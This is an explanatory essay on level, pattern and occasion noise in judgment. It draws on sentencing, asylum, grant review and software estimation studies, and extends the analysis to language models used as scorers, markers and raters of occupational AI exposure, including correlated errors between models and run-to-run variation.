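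The cautious version fits the evidence better. In the federal study, the remainder for prison time is 12 squared years, nearly twice the level noise of 6.5. The remainder includes occasion noise, so stable pattern noise is larger than level noise only if occasion noise makes up less than about half of the remainder. The structure already found makes that quite likely, but the study can't prove it.

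The ranking also depends on what one measures. The same judges, with the same 16 cases, produced these shares of variance:

| Measure | Cases | Judges | Judge-by-case remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison time | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Severity of the whole sentence | 20% | 65% | 15% |

For supervised time, level noise is about 2.0 years and the remainder 1.9, both longer than the average of 20 months. For fines, the remainder dominates, and most of it arises because some judges tie the fine closely to the sum stolen and others don't.

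For the severity of the whole sentence, level noise is about twice the remainder. To measure severity, the researchers had each judge rate nine combinations of prison, supervision and fine, then used those ratings to score the judge's own sentences. Two judges who impose identical sentences can therefore get different scores if one considers three years in prison harsh and the other doesn't. In a further analysis, Clancy and colleagues traced 39% of the variance to such differences in perception and 16% to actual harshness or leniency. Much of the level noise in this measure comes from how judges use the scale, which would make no difference to the defendant.

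Asylum decisions are an exception where level noise does affect people directly. The book by Kahneman and colleagues, as quoted in one review, gives chances of success from 5% to 88%, depending on the judge. Suppose the judges at the two extremes saw the same 100 applicants. They would disagree about at least 83 of them, because one grants 83 more applications than the other, and about 93 at most, if the strict judge granted only applications that the lenient judge refused. That leaves very little room for pattern noise. A pair from the middle of the range, though, might disagree mainly about which applicants to believe.

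Level noise seems to be small among people who review grant applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured how far each score was from the average score for the same application. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in this distance, while the application explained 24.1% and 55.2% was unexplained. The distance doesn't show whether a score was above or below the average, so these figures don't separate level noise from pattern noise. But a reviewer who was much harsher than the others would consistently be far from the average, and there were evidently few such reviewers.

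People who write the answer keys for AI tests show the same imbalance. A benchmark is a set of questions used to score AI systems, and its answer key often comes from human judgment. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which six people judged 2,379 items on everyday matters, such as whether a camper who meets a bear will feel happy. After the researchers converted every answer to 0 or 1, level noise ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 and was below 0.07 in seven of the eight sets of items.

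Their figures for "pattern noise", around 0.4, are the standard deviation of the column averages, so they mostly reflect that some statements are true and others false. Kejriwal and colleagues point out that this number is 0.49 even when everyone agrees perfectly that 60 statements out of 100 are plausible. They propose a modified version, based on how much the level of disagreement varies between items, but neither version measures pattern noise as the book defines it.

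The book's pattern noise appears in the line they label "residual", with values from 0.047 to 0.073. They judge it to be about as large as level noise, but they are comparing a variance (the residual) with a standard deviation (level noise). The square root of the residual is 0.22 to 0.27, which is larger than level noise in every set and 12 times as large in one. The six people said "yes" about equally often but differed over which items deserved it.

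In a larger audit, 244 paid online workers judged 2,000 sentences such as "He drinks milk", with five workers per sentence. All five agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and they split three to two on 254. The average variance within a sentence is 0.07, much the same as among the six people. Each worker saw only about 41 sentences on average, so the data are too sparse to separate level noise from pattern noise cleanly. ChatGPT scored lower where the workers disagreed, matching the majority on 95% of a sample of unanimous sentences but only 70% of a sample of those split three to two.

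### Is pattern noise really error?

When Judge B is lenient with robbers, he may have a reason. Clancy and colleagues asked judges, after they had sentenced a case, what the sentence was mainly for. For a young first offender who had been an accomplice in an armed robbery, 39% said deterring others, 25% said rehabilitation and 18% said deterring the offender himself. Across the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him tended to give shorter ones. The researchers acknowledge that judges may have chosen the goal afterwards to justify the sentence, but it still seems unlikely that the differences between their sentences are all random.

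Values affect a judge's overall severity too. In a subsample of 116 judges, Clancy and colleagues found that factors unrelated to the cases accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison time. These were mostly the judges' views on punishment, along with their politics and region. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback likewise conclude that differences in sentencing philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity before the federal sentencing guidelines.

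Kahneman and colleagues accept this, writing that pattern noise "reflects the values, preferences, and tastes of individuals". They object to those differences affecting decisions made on an organization's behalf. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman on people who are "supposed to be interchangeable" within an organization. A defendant doesn't choose the judge, and the judge speaks for the court. When judges with different philosophies of punishment are assigned by lottery, similar people serve very different terms, even if each philosophy is thoughtful.

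This reply seems right for sentencing, and it requires only that like cases be treated alike, not that there be a correct sentence. But although it establishes that judges should agree, it leaves open whose values they should agree on. Clancy and colleagues describe guidelines as a way of replacing the judges' own order with a commission's. The federal guidelines did bring judges' average sentences closer together. By 1988–93, the gap between two typical judges was down to about 11%, or 3.9 months, according to Anderson and colleagues.

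The objection is harder to answer when judges differ in what they know. Suppose two claims adjusters each estimate a roof claim and a car claim, and each claim will really cost $10,000. One adjuster knows roofs and estimates $10,000 for the roof, but falls back on the office's usual figure of $7,000 for the car. The other knows cars and does the reverse. Both average $8,500, so there is no level noise. With the estimates in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is 4.5, of which 2.25 is bias² and 2.25 is pattern noise². All of the pattern noise comes from one adjuster knowing something that the other doesn't.

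In the error equation, this is still error. If the company averages the two estimates of each claim, it gets 8.5 both times, and the mean squared error falls from 4.5 to 2.25. If it instead removes the noise by making everyone use the standard figure of 7, the mean squared error rises to 9. The best policy is to send roofs to one adjuster and cars to the other, which reduces the error to zero. The company could discover this policy only by studying the pattern before removing it.

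Real organizations rarely know which disagreements are of this kind. Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Perhaps each expert noticed something different, or perhaps experts have stronger tastes. The researchers grant that a panel which always agrees may be too uniform to catch mistakes, but they compare an unreliable review to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C from one moment to the next, which nobody can use however good the reason for the variation.

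That comparison is fair when one reading decides the matter. When a group pools its judgments, differences in knowledge can help. Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues (2022), in *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence*, debate whether noise hinders a group or helps it find solutions. Pooling halved the two adjusters' error, which was possible because they had not been trained to give the same answer.

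## Occasion noise: how one judge differs from day to day

To tell a federal judge's lasting dislike of one offender from a bad afternoon, an investigator needs that judge to sentence the same case again, late enough not to recognise it. The second judgment splits pattern noise into two parts:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The squares add up because the two parts are independent, as the Los Angeles Review of Books notes in its review of the book.

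When a judge decides the same case twice, both judgments contain the judge's stable reaction to that case. Subtracting one judgment from the other removes that reaction and leaves the difference between two occasion errors. This difference has twice the variance of a single occasion error, so occasion noise² is half the average squared difference. Pattern noise² among the federal judges was 12 squared years. If they had sentenced the same cases again six months later, and the average squared difference between the two sentences was 8 squared years, occasion noise² would be 4 and stable pattern noise² would be 12 − 4 = 8.

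People at work rarely judge the same thing twice under the same conditions, so researchers usually have to arrange for them to do so. Judges may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, which hides occasion noise, or they may have learned something since then that gives them a good reason to change it, which makes occasion noise look too large.

### Seven software estimators

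In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced software consultants estimate some of the same tasks twice. In each of three half-day sessions, held about a month apart, each consultant read 20 requests for changes to a database system and estimated how many hours each change would take. Six tasks appeared in two different sessions, mixed in with 48 that appeared only once. Grimstad and Jørgensen assumed that nobody would recognise the repeats.

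The researchers measured inconsistency by how far the higher estimate exceeded the lower one, so 10 hours and 15 hours are 50% apart. The median difference was 50% and the mean was 71%. On the insurers' noise index, which divides the difference by the average of the two figures, the median would be 40%. The median for two different underwriters was 55%, so these consultants disagreed with themselves nearly as much as the underwriters disagreed with each other. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, but much of that arises because some tasks are obviously bigger than others.

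Grimstad and Jørgensen print all 84 of the repeated estimates, and these are enough to separate the three kinds of noise. The estimates run from 1 hour to 80, so it makes sense to compare ratios by taking logarithms first. An analysis of variance then gives:

| Component | Share of system noise² | Typical size (multiply or divide by) |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 33% | 1.5 |
| Stable pattern noise | 27% | 1.4 |
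| Occasion noise | 40% | 1.5 |

Occasion noise is the largest single component here, though it is smaller than the two stable components combined. This fits Kahneman and colleagues' report that occasion noise was smaller than the differences among individuals in every case they reviewed where its share could be measured. The shares are rough because they come from only seven people, and one consultant, whose estimates were more than twice the group's typical figure, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the spread in levels.

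This consultant was also the most consistent of the seven, with a median difference of only 11%. In an earlier experiment, which compared estimates with the hours actually worked, the consultant's median error was 81%. As Grimstad and Jørgensen point out, someone who answers "10 hours" to every question has no occasion noise, but their estimates are useless.

The researchers think estimates in real projects may be even less consistent, because the study's task descriptions left out the irrelevant details that real ones contain. Estimates for larger tasks weren't more consistent either. When both estimates of a task were above eight hours, they differed by 93% on average.

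### Stable and unstable taste

Repeated ratings can also show how much of a person's judgment other people share. In an online experiment, 40 people rated the beauty of 50 faces from 1 to 7, then rated them all again in a new random order. Another 40 did the same for abstract computer-generated objects, and 44 for grids of randomly coloured squares.

For faces, one person's two ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, while the ratings of two different people had a correlation of 0.34. What two people have in common is shared taste, so it accounts for about 34% of the variation. A person's two ratings have both shared taste and stable personal taste in common, so personal taste accounts for 62 − 34 = 28%. The other 38% is unstable. The same subtraction works for the other two groups:

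| Rated for beauty | Shared | Stable personal | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Objects | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Coloured grids | 0% | 7% | 93% |

These shares are approximate, and they leave out level noise because a correlation ignores whether someone tends to give high ratings. People disagreed completely about both the objects and the grids, so it took the repeated ratings to show that they had real preferences among the objects and almost none among the grids. Stable personal taste corresponds to stable pattern noise, though "noise" is only a label here, since people don't need to agree about beauty.

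The split between shared and personal variance also depends on the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variance is larger than personal variance when people judge how masculine a face is, but smaller when they judge how trustworthy it is.

Measuring occasion noise takes at least two ratings per person, but estimates from only two are unreliable. In a laboratory study, students rated each of 66 faces ten times. With only two of the ten rounds, the estimated share of stable taste that the students had in common ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on the pair of rounds. The estimates settled down after about six rounds. The consultants' figures also rest on two estimates per task, so they deserve the same caution.

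### A harsh day and a harsh sentence

Suppose a judge gives a robber 10 years and a fraudster 4 on a Monday, then gives them 13 and 5 on a Friday months later. The robber's sentence has risen by 3 years and the fraudster's by 1. The average increase of 2 years is a day-wide shift in the judge's harshness. The remaining differences, +1 year for the robber and −1 for the fraudster, are fluctuations on the individual cases.

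An audit held only on that Friday would count the shift as level noise and the fluctuation as pattern noise, so in a one-session audit

measured level noise² = stable level noise² + day-wide shifts²

measured pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + case-by-case fluctuation²

Occasion noise is pattern noise only when it varies from case to case, though Kahneman and colleagues classify all of it that way. A teacher who marks a whole class in one bad mood is unfair to the class but still ranks the pupils correctly. If the teacher's severity varies from script to script, the ranking changes.

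Each pair of sessions had two repeated tasks in common, so a consultant who was more pessimistic in the later session should have raised both estimates. In the 15 pairs where both estimates changed, they moved in the same direction in eight and in opposite directions in seven, so this small test shows little sign of pessimistic days. Most of the inconsistency seems to have arisen separately for each task, perhaps because the consultant imagined a different way of doing the work.

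Some influences that last all day don't change a judge's average. Kahneman and colleagues cite Uri Simonsohn's finding that college admissions officers give more weight to academic strengths on cloudy days and to other strengths on sunny ones. On a cloudy day, applicants with good grades gain and the others lose. The officer's average may hardly change, and a one-day audit would count the effect as pattern noise.

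### What changes a judge's mind

The book lists mood, stress, fatigue, the weather and the previous case among the causes of occasion noise. For example, US asylum judges are 19% less likely to grant asylum after approving the previous two cases. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so a judge who has just approved two cases feels that a denial is due.

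The effect is troubling for the applicant who comes third, but it is small compared with the differences between judges. The two judges with grant rates of 88% and 5% sat in the same Miami courthouse. A 19% cut would lower the first judge's rate to about 71%, still far above the second's.

The effect of fatigue is harder to establish, because patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early. In a study of nearly 700,000 primary care visits, doctors prescribed opioids more often toward the end of the day. Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers and referrals to physiotherapy did not follow the same pattern, which is evidence against the explanation that late patients were in more pain.

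Most of the evidence on mood comes from experiments that induce a mood. In one, people who had watched a cheerful five-minute video were three times as likely as those who had not to say they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Results like this show that mood can affect a judgment, but not how much ordinary mood changes affect professional judgments. Sood and Gelman's complaint about weak studies is another reason for caution.

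Even if all these causes are real, they may explain little of the total occasion noise. Michael Kahana and his colleagues had 79 people memorise lists of words in 23 sessions on separate days, and recorded sleep, alertness, time of day, practice and the difficulty of the lists. Together these factors explained only 11% of the variation in a person's performance. The best predictor was how well the person had done on the previous list. The study tested memory rather than judgment, but Kahneman and his colleagues think it very likely that judgment varies for similar internal reasons.

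Sampling from memory may be one cause of occasion noise. Sundh and colleagues describe models in which a person bases each judgment on a few past experiences that happen to come to mind. On another occasion, the person recalls different experiences and so gives a different answer, even if they have slept well and the weather is the same.

### When context is bias and when it is noise

The Conversation reports Kahneman's example of a fingerprint analyst who looks at the same print twice. If the analyst sees only the print and calls it a match the first time but inconclusive the second, that is noise. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing that the ballistics evidence points elsewhere, Kahneman calls it bias.

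Psychologists may call the effect of an irrelevant detail on a judgment a "bias". In the error equation, that effect can count as bias, noise or both, depending on how the detail varies across judgments. Suppose a detail adds two years to any sentence. If every judge learns it, all the sentences go up by two years, which changes the bias and adds no noise. If a random half of the judges learn it, the average goes up by one year and each sentence is one year above or below that average. This adds one year to the bias and one squared year to noise². If a detail adds two years for half the judges and takes two off for the rest, the bias doesn't change and noise² goes up by four squared years.

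A context effect therefore counts as noise to the extent that the context varies between judgments for reasons irrelevant to the case. The asylum judges all seem to share the same psychological bias, but most of its effect is noise because it helps one applicant and harms another depending on which cases the judge happened to hear earlier.

### Asking the same person twice

Averaging removes occasion noise, so a person should be able to improve an estimate by making it twice. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After answering them all, people unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer to each. One group did so at once and another three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan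 they had registered in advance. The figures are mean squared errors:

| | First answer | Second answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row the average beats both answers, even though the second answer is worse than the first. The benefit of waiting is less certain. Vul and Pashler found that the delay roughly doubled the improvement over the first answer, from 47 to 95. In the replication the delay made almost no difference to that improvement (48 and 50), although it increased the improvement over the second answer. Because participants were asked for a different answer the second time, neither experiment cleanly measures occasion noise.

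A second person helps more. To see why, call a person's lasting error on a question, relative to the group's average error, the *personal error*. The expected squared errors are:

- one answer: bias² + personal error² + occasion noise²
- two answers from one person, averaged: bias² + personal error² + ½ occasion noise²
- one answer each from two people, averaged: bias² + ½ personal error² + ½ occasion noise²

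Asking the same person again leaves the personal error untouched, while asking somebody else halves it too. Neither reduces the bias that everyone shares.

van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured these terms with nearly 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's competitions. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant plastic champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000, and many guessed more than once. Once the researchers had removed the effect of learning, personal error² was about twice occasion noise². With values of 2 and 1, a single guess has a squared error of 3 on top of the shared bias. Two guesses from one person bring it down to 2.5, and one guess each from two people to 1.5. Even endless guesses from one person would bring it down only to 2, which is as good as averaging about one and a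 half people.

In this competition, averaging a player's two guesses reduced squared error by 16–18% compared with the individual guesses when both were made at the same moment, and by about 30% when they were made more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. But the correlation between the two guesses also fell with longer gaps, from above 0.8 to about 0.5, as one would expect if people gradually forget their first answer and the reasoning behind it. Measured occasion noise therefore depends on the gap between judgments, and ratings made minutes apart probably understate how much a person varies over weeks.

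When waiting isn't practical, people can make a second estimate by arguing against their first. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig told participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again from that new perspective. According to Kahneman and colleagues, averaging the two estimates gave about half the benefit of a second person's opinion.

The software consultants had relatively more occasion noise than the casino's visitors, so asking one of them repeatedly would help a little more. By the same formula, endless estimates from one consultant would be about as good as one estimate each from 1.7 consultants, so a manager would do better to ask two consultants once each.

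## Treating different models as different judges

Several language models that score the same cases are the closest parallel to several underwriters or federal judges. In this section, a judge is one model with one fixed set of instructions. As in the sentencing table, differences between the judges' averages are level noise, and the remainders are pattern noise.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) offers a small example. Three models scored 73 claims from three AI research tools on a scale from 1 to 5, with these averages:

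| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 | 3.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 | 3.54 |

If each tool counts as a case, level noise is 0.45 points and pattern noise is 0.11. The models rank the tools in the same order and differ mainly in how high they score them overall. Pattern noise is probably much larger on single claims, because each figure in the table is an average over many claims. Averaging cancels most of a model's deviations on particular claims but not its overall tendency to score high or low.

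### One model or several

These differences are system noise only if a case could have gone to any of the models. This happens when a company sends each request to whichever model is cheapest at the moment, or when each school in a district picks its own marking software. An organization that sends every case to one model has no noise of this kind.

Its errors are not necessarily smaller, though. Suppose the two claims adjusters, whose estimates had a mean squared error (MSE) of 16, had been two models. A company that used only the first would have an MSE of 26 (25 from bias² and 1 from occasion noise²). One that used only the second would have an MSE of 6 (1 from bias², 4 from shared case error and 1 from occasion noise²). The average of 26 and 6 is 16, so a company that picks one model blindly can expect the same error as a company that uses both at random. With a single judge, level and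 pattern errors become bias and shared case error, which a noise audit can't detect. The company gains consistency, and it can correct the bias if it learns the true costs.

A company can also change judges unintentionally, when its supplier replaces one version of a model with another. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight models rated, from 0 to 1, how much of each task in UK civil service job adverts AI could do. The researchers then rescored 10,000 adverts with older versions of two of the models. The older versions gave scores about 0.1 lower and ranked the jobs differently. For Llama, the old and new versions' scores had a correlation of 0.54, and for Nova only 0.36. Two current models made by different developers agreed better than that, with a correlation of 0.68. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found that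 switching between versions from one developer disrupted ratings as much as switching developers.

### What counts as faithful

MÖVE is a benchmark that tests 39 models on work for the German public sector, such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them. A language model, GPT-4o Mini, does part of the marking, such as judging whether an answer is faithful to its source. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) checked this marking in *MÖVE* by having GPT-4o Mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each. They also had three models from different companies (GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3) score the same 200 outputs for each measure.

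When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation of its scores averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the measure. Across the three judges, the standard deviation averaged between 0.100 and 0.221. Dalerci and colleagues describe the variance between judges as two to four times the variance within one, but those are ratios of standard deviations. The variance between judges is about 5 times the variance within one for faithfulness, which had the smallest spread between judges, and about 17 times for the measure with the largest. Some of the spread between judges is run-to-run variation, but removing it would lower the faithfulness standard deviation only from 0.10 to about 0.09, if the other two judges vary between runs as much as GPT-4o Mini does.

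Most of the disagreement seems to be pattern noise. Mistral's average score for faithfulness was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823. If Llama's average lies between them, differences in level make up less than a fifth of the variance between the judges. Krippendorff's alpha and the rank correlation also suggest this. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it falls when one judge is consistently stricter than another. A rank correlation ignores such differences. If the judges differed only in level, alpha would be low and the rank correlation high, but for faithfulness alpha was 0.51 and the rank correlation was 0.55.

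The researchers read the outputs on which the judges disagreed most and found that GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Both would accept an answer that sticks to the source's wording, but only Llama would accept one that draws a reasonable conclusion from it. The stricter standard therefore causes mostly pattern noise, because it affects only some of the answers. The federal judges' disagreement about how serious fraud is compared with robbery also caused pattern noise in their sentences.

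Since MÖVE uses only GPT-4o Mini for its published scores, its ranking contains no noise between judges. GPT-4o Mini's strict standard still applies, and it presumably lowers the scores of some of the 39 models more than others. Dalerci and colleagues think strictness may be the right choice for public administration, where answers should stay close to the documents.

### Which jobs could AI do?

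Economists often have a language model rate how "exposed" each occupation is to AI, then compare the ratings with pay or employment. A researcher could use any of several models, so the literature as a whole is a system with interchangeable judges. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three recent models rate the same tasks using the most widely used rubric. The models' average exposure ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and their agreement was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, which also includes the original GPT-4, reports that 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks are exposed, depending on the model.

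The agreement figure mixes level noise with pattern noise. Suppose two models score the same tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and one averages 0.14 while the other averages 0.51. Even if both rank the tasks identically, they must give different scores to at least 37% of them, so they can agree on at most 63%. If the 57% agreement is between the two models whose average scores are furthest apart, the difference in level alone could explain most of their disagreement.

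There is also evidence of pattern noise. Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate". For instance, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rates them as much less exposed. According to Mint's *Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which jobs are most exposed*, the models agreed most on physical jobs and least on supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work.

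The choice of model also changed the economic conclusions. In Yin and colleagues' analysis of counties, the estimated effect of exposure was significantly negative with one model and slightly positive, but not statistically significant, with another.

Other researchers find much better agreement on the order of jobs. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, yet the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. A cut-off can turn a modest difference in level into a large difference in share. If the job scores follow a bell curve of the same width under every model, the average scores of the two extreme models are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, that would be 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1.

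Henseke and colleagues therefore use each job's rank instead of its score, which removes level noise. Pattern noise remains and can change a result. In one analysis of job adverts, after controlling for how easily each job can be done from home, the association between exposure and vacancies after 2022 was positive and significant with seven models' ranks, but small and negative with two others. Since ranks have the same average and spread under every model, the difference must come from how the models order the jobs. But the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs narrowed with all nine models' ranks.

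We can roughly split the noise in the civil service study into level noise and pattern noise. The intraclass correlation, the share of all variance that comes from real differences between tasks, was 0.69, which leaves 31% as system noise. The average rank correlation between models was 0.76. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, which ignores differences in the models' average scores, level noise accounts for about 10% of the total variance and pattern noise, including any run-to-run variation, for about 22%. The ratio of level noise to pattern noise was similar for the federal judges' prison terms. The models disagreed most about junior clerical tasks. Roughly half of them scored such tasks near zero and the other half scored them high, usually because they interpreted the need for a human presence differently.

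How much models disagree depends heavily on the question. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated the content of Chinese job adverts. The intraclass correlation for a single model was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models and 0.57 for "human complementarity", so noise rose from 8% to 43% of the variance with the same models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three newer models and a rubric built around reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The models' average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the occupation scores from two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had a correlation of 0.97.

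The better agreement could be due to the newer models or to the different rubric. Yin's explanation for the instability points to the rubric. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), she suggests that the disagreement may reflect uncertainty about what "exposure" means, since partly automating a few tasks is very different from eliminating a job. If she is right, the models are to some extent scoring different things, and there is no single true value to check their scores against.

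### Two examiners and seven models

Exam marking makes it possible to compare models with people on the same cases. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used 120 short texts by 30 American college students of Chinese. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave every text an overall mark from 0 to 6. The researchers analysed the people and the models separately, with the method that Cronbach and his co-workers developed. These are the variance components that involve the rater:

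| Component | Stories: people | Stories: models | Emails: people | Emails: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater (level noise²) | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Rater by student | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Rater by task | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |
| Total (system noise²) | 0.218 | 0.511 | 0.242 | 0.605 |

If a case is one text, everything below the first line is pattern noise. A rater may favour one student's writing in both texts, mark one task more harshly than the other, or react to a single text. The remainder also contains run-to-run variation, because each rater's marks were recorded only once.

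The models' system noise is 0.7 or 0.8 marks, compared with about 0.5 for the examiners. Level noise makes up about 40% of the examiners' noise², but only 7% of the models' for stories and none for emails. Adjusting every model's marks to the same average would therefore reduce noise very little. For stories, noise² would fall from 0.511 to 0.475.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Both examiners had marked this exam professionally, while the seven models spanned several generations, and the oldest may account for much of the scatter. The estimate of level noise among humans also depends on the difference between only two people. The result still shows that models with similar average marks can disagree considerably about individual students.

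### When models make the same mistake

Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 10 across cases, after removing its average error. If the errors of different models are uncorrelated, all 10 is noise. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6, 6 of the 10 is shared case error and only 4 is noise. The models are equally inaccurate in both situations, but a noise audit would measure less than half as much noise in the second. Averaging ten models would reduce the variance from 10 to 1 in the first situation, but only to 6.4 in the second.

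Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. The first set covers 71 models and has four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. In the second set, which covers 349 models and has up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

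Choosing models from different companies would not help much. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and co-workers, using a different measure, reached the same conclusion about more capable models.

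Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger fraction of a good model's errors because it makes fewer of them. But these mistakes are very unlikely to explain agreement this widespread among weaker models.

The third dataset is closer to the judgments in the error equation. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and treated the difference as the model's error. For two typical models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates the shared error, because any mistake in the human rating enters both differences. Even if the two models and the human all made independent errors of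 the same size, the correlation would be 0.5.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model marks another. If the marker gives the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it counts that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers consistently overstated the accuracy of weaker models.

In hiring, agreement among models affects who gets an interview. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't necessarily all error. But if one firm's model wrongly ranks an applicant low, the other firms' models may do the same.

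The three models that scored research claims seem to share errors too. One of the paper's authors scored the same 73 claims, giving averages of 1.96 for Luna, 2.16 for DR Tulu and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research. If those scores are correct, the models together overrate Luna by 0.35 points, DR Tulu by 0.80 and Gemini Deep Research by 1.05. The shared case error then has a standard deviation of 0.29, well above the pattern noise of 0.11. Three tools and one human scorer are too few for a general conclusion, but models can agree on the order of the tools and still be wrong about the gaps between them.

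A comparison with people in the civil service study was more reassuring. Fifteen experts scored 71 of the tasks, and the researchers repeatedly split the experts into groups of seven and eight. The average of the eight models correlated at 0.87 with the average of the seven experts, nearly as high as the 0.89 between the two groups of experts. The experts disagreed with each other far more than the models did, with an alpha of 0.36, against 0.67 for the models on the full set of tasks. Any errors the models shared on these tasks were either small or shared by the experts.

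## Run-to-run variation in a model, and whether it is occasion noise

The researchers would have had to submit exactly the same texts again to find out how much of the seven models' disagreement about the Chinese exam was run-to-run variation. In this section, the judge is one version of a model with a fixed prompt and settings. Each run starts in a fresh context that contains nothing from earlier runs.

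*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists four reasons why repeated requests give different outputs: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, unannounced model updates and expert routing. Expert routing occurs in models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts".

### Sampled tokens

At ordinary temperatures the software draws each token at random, so two runs rarely produce the same text. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated everyday requests, such as one for gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, about 99% of the answers from both gpt-4o-mini and a small Llama model were distinct.

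Differently worded answers can still contain the same judgment. When GPT-4o Mini, the marker in *MÖVE*, scored the same output repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made no significant difference to accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Occasion noise is the variation in the score or answer, which may be much smaller than the variation in the surrounding text.

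Users often can't tell how random a model's sampling is. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) describes 200 requests to each of six models hosted on their providers' servers. The researchers left the temperature at its default, which the providers don't disclose. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

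### How one token changes a long answer

The longer an answer is, the more likely two runs are to diverge. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing between two runs that have matched so far. A 10-token answer would differ about 1% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 63% and a 5,000-token answer 99%. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so the working will almost always differ between two runs, though both may still reach the same conclusion.

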